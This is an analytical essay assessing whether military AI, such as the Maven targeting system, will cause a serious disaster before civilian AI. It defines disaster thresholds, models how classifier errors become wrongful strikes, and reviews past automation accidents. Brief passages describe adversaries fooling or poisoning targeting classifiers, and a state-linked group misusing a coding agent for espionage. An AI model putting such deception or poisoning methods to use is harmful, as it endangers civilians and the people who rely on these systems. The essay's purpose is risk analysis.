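# The argument that military AI will cause serious harm before civilian AI

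## What the claim says and which military systems it concerns

The claim is that the first serious AI disaster will come from military AI rather than civilian AI. Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use to find, choose or attack targets, or to advise the people who do. Civilian AI is AI that companies, public bodies and individuals use outside armed forces. A serious AI disaster is a single event, or a closely linked series of events, that causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage and to which AI materially contributed.

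Three reasons favour the prediction:

- Weapons exist to kill and destroy, so a mistake about the target costs lives at once.
- An enemy works to make military systems fail, by deceiving sensors, breaking into software or doing something nobody trained the system for.
- War and rivalry push armed forces to field systems before they have finished testing them.

Four count against it:

- Military procurement is slow, which may leave civilian AI years ahead in actual use.
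- Armed forces test weapons before they field them.
- Rules require human judgment over the use of force, so a person may catch the machine's mistake.
- Armies absorb failures as ordinary losses of war, so even a large one might never count as an AI disaster.

Lethality and adversaries affect how likely a given use is to go wrong and how many people die when it does. Urgency and procurement affect when the systems arrive and what condition they are in. Absorbed losses affect only whether anyone would recognise the disaster afterwards. A reader can therefore accept all three reasons in favour and still reject the prediction, because a less dangerous technology may cause the first disaster simply because far more people use it.

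Some of the reasons are also less clear-cut than a list suggests. Haste is official policy in at least one country. Lawfare reports that US Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, ordering AI into a variety of military systems, stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Buying slowly does not guarantee that systems are safe, either. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces military accidents partly to flaws in the way armed forces acquire and develop software, with the navigation software of the US destroyer McCain as one case.

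### Three kinds of system

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and proposes targets or actions for a person to approve. It fires nothing itself.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or kinds of target, that an operator has selected. One example is a torpedo that steers by sound towards a ship the operator has selected. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) point out in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* that navies already had sound-homing torpedoes in the Second World War.

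An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons are called "killer robots" in public debate, but they are older and more ordinary than the name suggests. Dozens of countries have guns on their warships that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles in the last seconds before impact. Maas and co-authors cite a 2017 survey that counted 49 deployed weapon systems able to engage targets without an operator's involvement.

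Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons, explains why the distinction matters for safety. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system could do before a person corrects it. Damage potential depends on how hazardous the task is in its setting (a self-driving car is more dangerous among pedestrians than on a closed track) and on how long the failure lasts before someone corrects it. A semi-autonomous system stops after each task and waits for approval, so a person can halt the error before the next engagement. If an autonomous system is supervised, the error lasts until the supervisor notices it, understands it and intervenes. An unsupervised weapon may keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

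Scharre gives an example of what a person can add. In April 1999, two American F-15E jets attacked a Serbian radar with a missile that a crew member steered remotely using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the outline of a church steeple appeared. With three seconds left, the crew member steered the missile into an empty field.

The three labels describe how a weapon is operated more than its hardware, and one weapon can move between them. The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has an automatic mode. After a Patriot battery shot down a British jet in 2003, the US Army ordered its batteries out of that mode, but one unit switched it back on because of a misunderstood order, according to Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018). Outsiders often cannot tell which mode an operator chose. A 2021 UN report suggested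 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya fully autonomously. Some drones in Ukraine can do the same, but Maas and colleagues found it difficult to establish whether anyone had used them that way.

Autonomous operation was still rare in late 2025. In an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that October, Scharre said that automated missile defences had existed since at least the 1980s, but militaries had not widely used their automatic modes in conflict. He also said that people still steered most of the drones in Ukraine remotely, and he expected the move to machine-speed warfare to take decades. For forecasts of the next few years, the systems to watch first are therefore those in which a person still gives the order, especially decision-support systems, because a single one can inform a whole air campaign.

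### From sensor data to strike

The best-documented decision-support system is the US military's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. The name "Maven" still covers a wider programme that includes separate target-recognition software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, distinguishes that programme from the Maven Smart System, the platform on which users see the results and act on them. US forces used the platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

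To see where the software enters, it helps to know how a staff plans strikes in the first place. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* sets out six steps, following the journalist Shashank Joshi of The Economist (CENTCOM is US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East):

1. A commander asks for targeting options in a given scenario.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, together with lists of places such as schools that forces must not strike.
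3. A specialist, the "weaponeer", matches targets with available munitions.
4. A lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of various strikes would be.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff turn the plan into orders for particular units.

AI is used most in the second step. Suppose a missile launcher is standing beside a warehouse. A satellite or drone photographs it, and the image joins a stream of other data. In CENTCOM's case, that stream came from 179 distinct sources in 2024, including radar, intercepted signals and documents. Computer-vision models, which are trained to recognise objects in images, label the launcher, and a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. Analysts are supposed to review and validate these labels, which are sometimes wrong. The software also cross-references classified databases with open material such as social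 media to suggest further targets.

At the third step, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit the launcher. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, orders the strike and watches the effects through the same sensors. This all happens on one shared map. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff previously did it in "about eight or nine systems", moving detections from one to another by hand. No lawyer appears in CSIS's account of the demonstration. Real strikes may still include a legal step, but the demonstration shows how short the path from detection to order can become.

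Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, form a further layer. Palantir connects them to Maven through a product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform, and Anthropic's Claude was the first such model on the military's classified networks. Accounts of their role differ somewhat. Defense One describes Claude as a sophisticated interface, an add-on that helps synchronise other modules and does not itself recommend targets. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, described a larger role to the journalist Katrina Manson. He said language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections, find patterns in them over time, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. The two accounts are compatible if the model never names a target, but its summary of the enemy's intent will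 still influence which box on the map the analyst clicks.

The choice of model for this role is not settled. In 2026 Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of Claude and kept its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Palantir says its software can work with other models.

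In both published accounts of Maven, a person approves each strike, but it is less clear whether a rule requires this. Defense One writes that Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets. Scharre told Rodriguez that senior officers say they want to keep a human in the loop, but that this is "not actually official US policy". Scharre is the better source on the policy's wording because he led the team that wrote its first version.

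The value of the approval depends on what the approver can see. Modern commanders, pilots and missile crews get most of their information from screens. Drawing on former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, Breaking Defense concludes that a person who depends on the machine for all the data is not really an independent check on it. Maven's founders intended the time saved on gathering data to go into better analysis, but fewer people now work on each target. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell with roughly 20 staff instead of more than 2,000.

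### Who has argued it

Several authors have made parts of this argument, but none of the most relevant works has a thesis about whether military or civilian disasters will come first.

Danzig comes closest to making this claim. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security, he argued that complex, opaque and novel technologies will produce accidents, unplanned interactions and sabotage, and that the American national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates" on a number of occasions. He included synthetic biology as well as AI, thought that humans in the loop offered little and declining protection, and held that nobody can reliably estimate the risks. He firmly predicted military failures there, but he gave no date and did not compare them with civilian ones. The comparison appears in his interview with Breaking Defense: makers of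 self-driving cars can test them on public roads, whereas no military test can really reproduce what an enemy will do. This is a good reason to expect surprises in a system's first battle, but it is little evidence of whether that battle will come before a civilian catastrophe. The article's worst example of people and automation failing together is civilian, the crash of Air France 447, which killed 228 people.

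Scharre's 2016 paper compares autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones. It again makes no comparison with civilian AI. Scharre points out that a military system has an opponent by definition, whereas everyone who runs a nuclear power plant wants it to run safely. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre adds that fear of falling behind could start a "race to the bottom" on safety, most acutely in wartime. The same article contains much of the opposing case. Armed forces have strong institutional reasons to want robust equipment, and they lag the private sector in adopting many technologies. Scharre also suggests that competition may have contributed to accidents with self-driving cars and airline autopilots, so haste is not unique to the military.

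Peter Eckersley's *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (2018), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, names four dangers of military AI: image classifiers that an enemy can fool, software that an enemy can hack, learning systems that behave unpredictably outside their training, and automated forces that accidentally escalate a conflict by reacting to one another. Eckersley thought AI was hard enough to deploy safely in peaceful settings, "let alone on battlefields". He was comparing difficulty and did not predict which setting would see serious harm first. Following his advice to keep AI out of targeting altogether would delay a military disaster.

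One argument concerns timing, though only within the military. Geist and Lohn, quoted in *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), expected the riskiest period to come immediately after AI enables a new capability, before users have learned its faults. If they are right, systems like Maven are most dangerous early on, which would support the prediction that military AI will cause serious harm before civilian AI does.

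Maas and colleagues judge autonomous weapons unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term and worry more about AI connected to nuclear forces. They set the threshold for a global catastrophe at one million deaths across several regions of the world, ten thousand times the figure of 100. They accept that swarms of armed drones could in principle inflict mass casualties on cities. Their doubts about cost and production at the scale of millions do not apply to an event that kills 100 people, which a few misdirected bombs could cause.

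The main dissent comes from *AI and Autonomy in War*, by CNA, a US research organisation that works for the military. It judges that the problems people commonly raise about AI pose a low risk of civilian casualties and friendly fire, because armed forces use any weapon within a larger process for applying force, while critics tend to look only at the machine. This is a serious objection, but it depends on that process staying intact, and Maven is promoted for compressing it.

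## What would count as the first serious AI disaster

Two people can agree on every fact about a mistaken air strike and still disagree about whether it was an AI disaster. They may differ over how much harm is enough, what part the AI must have played, whether harm from a system that worked as intended counts, and whether deaths in separate places should be counted together. Most of the possible answers make one sector, military or civilian, more likely to count as having the first disaster, so a forecaster who doesn't settle these questions in advance can claim to have been right whichever sector fails first.

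### How much harm

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out how the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, grades AI incidents by severity. It defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. One death makes an incident serious. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources.

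Neither of the OECD's upper grades suits the question of which sector will cause serious harm first. People have already died in self-driving car crashes, so the first "serious incident" has already happened. "Disaster" is closer to what people fear, but it sets no numerical threshold and depends on the capacity to cope, which varies from place to place. For example, a large country can cope with a strike that kills 150 people, but the village that was bombed cannot.

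Fixed numbers are easier to apply, and several laws and forecasting sites use similar ones. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, covers risks of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's law originally set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), but the amended text from the New York State Senate uses California's figures. The forecasting site Metaculus has one question with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion and another with a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. An MIT study used a far higher death toll, defining a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*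 (2026).

The ratio between deaths and dollars in a threshold matters as much as the threshold's size. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a question on a prediction market, counts each death as $10 million in losses, so 60 deaths and $400 million in damage together reach the threshold. The higher Metaculus question implies $200 million per death, and the MIT figures imply $100,000. Military errors mostly kill people, while a civilian outage or cyberattack can cost billions and kill few. The higher Metaculus threshold therefore makes military AI more likely to cause the first disaster that qualifies, because 1,000 deaths are much easier to reach than $200 billion in damage. Civilian AI is more likely to come first under the MIT threshold, where the dollar figure is easier to reach than the number of deaths.

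The working threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage uses the same ratio of deaths to dollars as Manifold's, but an event must reach one of the two figures on its own, without adding deaths and damage together. The figures are high enough that somebody will probably investigate the event, and low enough that one could plausibly happen within a few years. Deaths and damage are still worth estimating separately, because military AI can reach one figure first and civilian AI the other.

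"Damage" should also mean things destroyed or work lost, not changes in share prices. A reader of *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a comparison of forecasts on the website LessWrong, asked whether the stock market's reaction to the Chinese model DeepSeek would count, since it moved the value of the technology sector by about $1 trillion. If it counted, civilian AI would already have caused the first disaster. The prediction market Manifold generally excludes swings in share prices.

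### What part the AI must have played

There are four tests of causation, ordered from loosest to strictest. Each adds a condition to the previous ones, so an event that fails one test also fails the stricter ones.

1. **Use:** somebody used AI somewhere in the chain of events.
2. **Contribution:** the harm would have been clearly less likely without the AI.
3. **Wrong output:** the AI's own output was wrong, for instance because it labelled a bus as a missile launcher.
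4. **No approval:** the AI acted without a person approving the harmful act.

The use test is the easiest for outsiders to apply, because journalists can often establish that a force used AI but rarely what the system showed its operators. The OECD's online incident monitor comes close to applying this test. Its entry on the Minab school strike, *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*, classes the strike as an AI incident because AI sped up and informed the final decisions, even though people made them. Software wrote the entry, and the OECD does not treat it as an official view. Once every headquarters and power company uses AI for something, however, every disaster will pass the test. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) explicitly rejects such a loose link and requires that the AI's own functioning led to the harm and that the harm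 would not have occurred without it.

The contribution test is slightly less strict than that, since it deals in likelihoods. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which explains when companies must report serious incidents, uses a similar test. A fault counts as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it, even if a human decision came in between. In one of the Commission's examples, a system misreads a medical scan, a doctor relies on the result, and the patient is harmed. The AI Act exempts military systems, but the reasoning applies equally well to an officer who relies on a targeting screen.

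The contribution test requires a comparison, and the choice of comparison can reverse the result. Suppose a staff without AI strikes 100 targets and gets 0.5% of them wrong, while the same staff with AI strikes 1,000 and gets 0.3% wrong. The AI has made each strike safer but raised the expected number of wrong strikes from 0.5 to 3. If most of those strikes were possible only because of the software, the fair comparison is between the total number of wrong strikes in each campaign, and the AI contributed to the harm.

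The wrong-output test misses that kind of harm, since a system can identify every object correctly and still lead staff to move so fast that they skip their own checks. Its advantage is that investigators can look up the system's outputs in a log. The Commission's guidance describes a malfunction partly as a failure to reach the performance that the maker has documented. By that description, a classifier with a documented accuracy of 95% is not malfunctioning when it gets one image in twenty wrong. But the guidance also lists misclassification among its examples of malfunction, which is the better rule for this test because a false label is a wrong output whatever error rate the manual gives.

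The case for the no-approval test is about responsibility. *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) includes a forecasting question that Manifold later copied. Under its rules, the AI is at fault if it designs a bridge that no human reviews and the bridge collapses. If an engineer who knows that the AI is fallible reviews the design and signs it off, the engineer is at fault. This is reasonable for bridges. In war, however, a person still approves most strikes, so the test would decide in advance that civilian AI came first, whatever the death counts. It would also give a few seconds at a screen the same weight as an engineer's review. The creator of Manifold's $1 billion question was less strict, and said that a case where people failed to check an AI as their contract required would be "a clear YES".

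The phrase "materially contributed" in the working definition corresponds to the contribution test. It includes cases where a person gave nominal approval and excludes those where the AI only formatted the briefing slides.

Some definitions also limit which AI systems count. Manifold's $1 billion question excludes "a simple narrow-purpose ML model", such as one for text recognition, and SB 53 applies only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An image classifier that finds missile launchers is arguably narrow and was probably trained with far less computing than that. Adopting these rules would exclude much of the AI that armed forces use to find targets.

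### Accidents and intended harm

If an autonomous weapon destroys exactly the tank column its commander wanted destroyed, killing 100 soldiers, the AI certainly contributed to those deaths. This seems to qualify under the OECD's wording, which covers use and deliberate misuse as well as malfunction. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths* likewise covers "accidental or deliberate" deaths and mentions weapons, and one trader there thought AI weapons would probably kill that many people within ten years. But counting intended killing leaves little to forecast, because an air campaign like the one Maven supported in Iran would make the prediction true merely because armies use AI to fight.

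By contrast, the Metaculus questions define an AI disaster very narrowly. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* explains that they require an AI system to behave unexpectedly, and that they exclude harm that a human ordered or that resulted from human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system. The negligence clause excludes many disasters, because investigators can usually find someone who should have been watching more closely.

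A better definition counts the deaths of people the operator did not intend to kill, such as those in a bombed school, even if every component worked to specification. It excludes the deaths of enemy soldiers whom a force meant to attack and could lawfully attack, such as those in a tank column.

Deliberate crimes need the same treatment in both sectors. A gang that uses a commercial model to shut down hospitals intends the harm, and so does an army that uses a targeting system to massacre civilians. Forecasters disagree about whether such cases count. Under the rules of Manifold's $1 billion question, a disaster that a human orders counts if the AI does the planning, but not if the AI only helps with research. It is defensible to include or exclude deliberate harm, but including the gang and leaving out the army would add a whole category of harm to one side only. The cleanest solution is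 to estimate unintended harm first, then make a second estimate that adds deliberate misuse in both sectors.

### One event or many

Military harm tends to come all at once. One missile can kill everyone aboard an aircraft, whereas a faulty car or a harmful chatbot usually kills one person or a few. The prediction that military AI will cause the first serious disaster is therefore more likely to come true if a disaster must be a single event than if deaths from separate events are added together.

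SB 53 and Manifold's $1 billion question both require a single event. A single event has a date, which makes it possible to say which sector came first. The argument against this requirement is that a hundred deaths are just as serious when they are spread across a hundred towns. Perset and Aranda accept that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that European financial regulators already require banks and insurers to add together related computer failures that share a root cause.

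Even people who write single-event rules find them hard to keep. The Manifold creator who ruled out cumulative damage also listed, as a qualifying example, a chatbot that persuades 100 people to kill themselves. The 1,000-death question requires one incident or a clearly linked chain, but its creator later agreed to count the total deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars, even if the fleet drives more safely than people. That is hard to reconcile with the contribution test, because a fleet that replaces worse drivers reduces the number of deaths. Its crashes therefore fail the test as a series, although a software fault may have caused each one.

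The working definition allows "a closely linked series", which is useful only with limits. It seems reasonable to require that the incidents come from the same fault in the same system within about a month. A software update that makes cars across a country misread a signal for one weekend would qualify, as would a classifier that mistakes ambulances for rocket launchers during a week of air strikes. Ten years of unrelated crashes would not qualify. Carlini's question uses a shorter window of three days.

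Any such limit excludes what Gomez and colleagues call "standing conditions", harms that continue at a low level with no beginning or end. They cite OpenAI's disclosure that about 500,000 weekly users of ChatGPT show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, and propose watching for abnormal changes in the rate of such harm. The total harm could exceed that of any single disaster, but there would be no date on which civilian AI became the first to cause serious harm.

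### Which sector a disaster belongs to

A disaster counts as military or civilian according to who was using the system at the time and for what purpose, regardless of who made the system or who was harmed. If a commercial model such as Claude contributes to a disaster while the military is running it inside Maven, the disaster is military.

European law draws the line in much the same place. Article 2 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its site along with Recital 24, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "with or without modification" and regardless of who uses them. Recital 24 says that such a system falls under the Act if somebody uses it for civilian purposes, even temporarily. A military surveillance drone therefore counts as civilian while it is on loan to a fire service.

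Deaths caused by an army's payroll or hospital software would count as neither military nor civilian AI harm, because the software is used inside the armed forces but has nothing to do with targets. State-backed hacking is also hard to classify. One incident that Gomez and colleagues examined was a campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to spy on critical infrastructure. If such a group caused a disaster, classifying it as military or civilian would depend on whether the group's members belonged to the armed forces, and outsiders might never find out.

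### Two invented cases

An air-defence unit guarding a port uses a classifier trained on radar tracks, which labels a climbing airliner as a cruise missile. The airliner is transmitting a normal civilian code, but the code appears on another screen. The operator has fifteen seconds to decide, sees the label and approves the shot, killing all 180 people aboard.

In the second case, a power company lets a software agent built on a commercial language model switch transmission lines without human approval. During maintenance, the agent mistakes a test signal for a real overload and disconnects three lines. This overloads the other lines, and 20 million people lose power for two days. Forty of them die, and the damage comes to $3 billion.

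| Test | Airliner | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Passes | Passes |
| Contribution | Passes, if a crew without the label would probably have held fire | Passes, unless the grid was about to fail anyway |
| Wrong output | Passes: the label was false | Passes: there was no overload |
| No approval | Fails: the operator approved the shot | Passes |

If the airliner goes down on a Monday and the power goes out that Friday, the first serious AI disaster is military under the first three tests and civilian under the no-approval test.

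Small changes to the facts can change the verdicts. If the airliner's transponder had failed and its track had looked so much like a missile's that any crew would have fired, the false label would have made no difference, and the case would pass only the use test. If a human dispatcher had approved the agent's switching plan, the blackout would fail the no-approval test, as the airliner case does. If hackers had ordered the agent to cut the power, its output would have been what its users wanted, so the blackout would get no further than the contribution test. It would then count only in the variant that includes deliberate misuse, and it would be a military disaster if the hackers were soldiers.

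The answer also depends on the threshold. The blackout, with 40 deaths, falls short on deaths alone. The order is reversed under the OECD's standard, because two days without power for 20 million people plainly disrupts a society, while most states can cope with the loss of one aircraft. Under the European Commission's draft, a disruption of infrastructure must be irreversible to qualify as serious. A grid that comes back after two days would probably not meet that condition unless the failure had wrecked equipment that takes years to replace, but the deaths would make the incident reportable anyway.

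The forecasting sites would also treat the airliner case differently. Manifold's $1 billion question counts an unintended strike by AI-led military hardware if it would not have happened under manual control. However, the rule against narrow models might disqualify the classifier. On Metaculus, the false label would count as a malfunction, but the result could depend on whether an inquiry blamed the operator for not looking at the other screen.

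## How a military AI error turns into deaths

A false label on a screen kills nobody by itself. Someone has to propose the labelled object as a target, a reviewer has to let it through, and a weapon has to hit it. The expected number of wrongful strikes is therefore a product:

*wrongful strikes per day = targets per day × misidentification rate × share of errors that review misses*

The misidentification rate is the share of proposed targets that are not lawful targets, such as a bus the software has labelled a missile launcher. Suppose a force handles 1,000 proposed targets a day, 2% of them are misidentified, and reviewers catch 90% of the errors. That leaves 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 2 wrongful strikes a day. If faster software raises the number of proposed targets to 5,000 a day, and hurried reviewers catch only 70% of the errors, there are 5,000 × 0.02 × 0.30 = 30 wrongful strikes a day.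 That is a fifteenfold increase, even though the misidentification rate is still 2%.

These inputs are invented, and the number of deaths also depends on how many people each wrongful strike kills, which varies enormously. One missile may hit an empty shed, while the one that hit a school in Minab on the first day of the 2026 Iran war killed at least 168 people. The chance that a single strike kills at least 100 people depends more on how often strikes hit crowded buildings than on the average death toll. If one wrongful strike in 200 kills that many, a 30-day campaign with 2 wrongful strikes a day has about a one in four chance of including such a strike. With 30 wrongful strikes a day, the expected number is 4.5, and at least one is nearly certain.

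### What the published figures on Maven show

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30%.

The Pentagon's figures measure whether the software recognises an object, so the remaining 40% is not the misidentification rate that the formula needs. Using it that way would give 40 wrongful strikes a day, assuming 1,000 targets a day and 90% of errors caught. Overlooking a truck lowers the score but kills no civilians, and analysts can discard a false label long before anyone proposes a target. The score also leaves out some real dangers, because software may recognise a building correctly without anyone knowing that it is now a school. Former military officials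 blamed the Minab strike on outdated data that people had entered into Maven, an error that no test of object recognition would have revealed.

The figures are also old. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no new accuracy rate. Katrina Manson's book on the project suggests that a single rate would be of little use. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the book, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed.

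More recent figures for targets per day mix up how many targets the software can process with how many the military strikes. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson's reporting, says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson puts the actual strikes in Iran at about 6,000 in the first ten days. By early April the total had passed 12,000, as Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. That is roughly 300 a day over some forty days, far below Maven's capacity. At the error rates of the first example, 12,000 targets would produce 24 wrongful strikes over the campaign. Manson also cautioned that the 1,000 strikes on the first day were not necessarily due to AI.

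Nobody has published the share of errors that Maven's reviewers miss. The evidence is anecdotal. Manson, for example, describes an army targeter who was sceptical at first and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as targets appeared. Staff cuts may have made things worse. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that Hegseth cut the Pentagon's civilian protection centre by about 90% and Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one.

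### When better identification saves lives

Supporters of military AI reply that it should be compared with people, who also bomb the wrong targets. This is a good argument, and Manson's book supports it with an example. American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot him, but Maven detected him in less than a second when the team later ran it on the same video. Software that did this reliably would save lives when civilians walk into view of a planned strike.

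Whether AI targeting reduces the total number of deaths depends on how many more strikes it makes possible. If the number of targets rises fivefold, wrongful strikes decline only if the misidentification rate multiplied by the share of errors missed falls by more than 80%.

| Case | Targets per day | Wrong | Missed by review | Wrongful strikes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 2% | 10% | 2 |
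| Half the error rate, same volume | 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 1 |
| Half the error rate, five times the volume | 5,000 | 1% | 10% | 5 |
| Break-even with equally good review | 5,000 | 0.4% | 10% | 2 |
| Break-even with weaker review | 5,000 | 0.13% | 30% | 2 |

In the third row, each strike is half as likely to be wrongful, yet the daily number of wrongful strikes has more than doubled.

However, extra volume causes extra deaths only if the software lengthens the target list. If a force has a fixed list of 10,000 targets, striking them in two days instead of ten raises the daily rate but not the total, so better identification would reduce deaths. The software seems likely to lengthen the list when difficulty finding targets had limited the campaign, and less likely to when the force was short of bombs.

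### Accidents with older automation

Accidents that predate modern machine learning show that people can cause the error themselves or have no time to act on it. The formula includes people only as a filter that removes the machine's errors.

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when its crew concluded that an approaching aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack. It was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The ship fired two missiles and killed all 290 people aboard. Recordings from Aegis, the ship's computerised combat system, later showed that the aircraft had been climbing and transmitting a civilian code, data that the crew had misread under stress.

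In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot system classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radar missile. Its crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. In April, a misunderstood order put one Patriot unit back in automatic mode, and it shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot. Armed forces have rarely used such automatic modes in war, so even a few accidents suggest a higher accident rate than the same number would over decades of constant use.

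In October 2007, during a South African training exercise at Lohatla, a computer-controlled anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned, swung round and fired on the soldiers beside it, killing nine and injuring fourteen. The army's inquiry blamed a mechanical fault. The deaths did not result from a misidentified target, and a reviewer would have had no proposed target to reject.

Only the Vincennes accident killed more than 100 people, and it did so because the mistaken target was an airliner. The officers in charge had full authority to hold fire. If a similar ship carried an AI classifier today, the crew could make the same mistake because the classifier mislabeled an airliner, or despite a correct label. Only the first case would be clear evidence against the AI.

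### Opponents who hide and deceive

In war, the software's error rate last month is a poor guide to its error rate next month, because the people it is used to find can watch what gets struck and change their behaviour.

An enemy's simplest response to automatic targeting is to hide. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. An overlooked tank does no harm to civilians, but hiding military targets also makes a larger share of the system's flags wrong. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of missile launchers and 1% of ordinary trucks. Among 1,000 launchers and 9,000 trucks, it flags 900 launchers and 90 trucks, so about 9% of its flags are wrong. If the enemy then moves 900 of the launchers into tunnels, the same classifier, with the same error rates, flags 90 launchers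 and 90 trucks, so half of its flags are wrong.

An army can do more direct damage by deceiving the classifier. It can build decoys, or move rockets in the kind of truck that delivers vegetables, so that the features the classifier learned no longer separate soldiers from civilians. It can also attack the software itself. ITPro's *Systems 'attacking each other by accident' the greatest risk of military AI* describes Eckersley's warning about "data poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts the examples a system learns from.

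Sometimes the war changes how things look without anyone intending it. Maven's algorithms performed poorly with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Manson describes the Americans adapting too, by calling Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms and retraining the models overnight. Error rates in a long war will therefore rise when the enemy changes its methods and fall when the engineers catch up. An error rate measured before the war won't reflect either change, and pre-war tests can cover only the tricks that testers think of.

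Reviewers could catch more errors if the software reported low confidence when it was likely to be wrong, but it may not. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. A reviewer who checked only the low-confidence targets would have missed most of the errors.

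This argument is strongest for a long war against a capable army that knows which software it faces. It is weaker when targets are easy to find. Matviyuk thought automatic targeting was effective in massive offensives where targets are not camouflaged, and fixed bases like many of those struck in Iran are hard to hide. Decoys fool human analysts as well as software.

### One fault in many copies

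Unlike two hundred human analysts, two hundred copies of a classifier tend to make the same mistake. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) makes a similar point about language models in war games. Every instance of a model has the same biases, so running it a thousand times measures its behaviour precisely but doesn't reveal those biases.

When errors share a cause, the chance of a disaster can rise even if the expected number of errors stays the same. Suppose there are 100 strikes, each with a 2% chance of being wrongful. If the errors are independent, the expected number is 2, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in ten thousand. If all 100 strikes instead depend on one classifier, which has a 2% chance of containing a fault that makes every strike wrongful, the expected number is still 2. But there is a 2% chance that all 100 are wrongful from a single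 cause, probably within days, as "a closely linked series" requires.

Real systems lie between these extremes. Every US combatant command uses the Maven Smart System, so the conditions for shared errors are present. For Ukraine, the project reduced more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen. Concentrating on the best ones probably lowered the average error rate, but it also made more detections depend on each algorithm. A single update can repair a shared fault in every copy, but only after someone has noticed the pattern, and people on the ground may be the first to see it.

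### When automated systems face each other

So far the errors have belonged to one side. When both sides automate, each system's response becomes the other's input.

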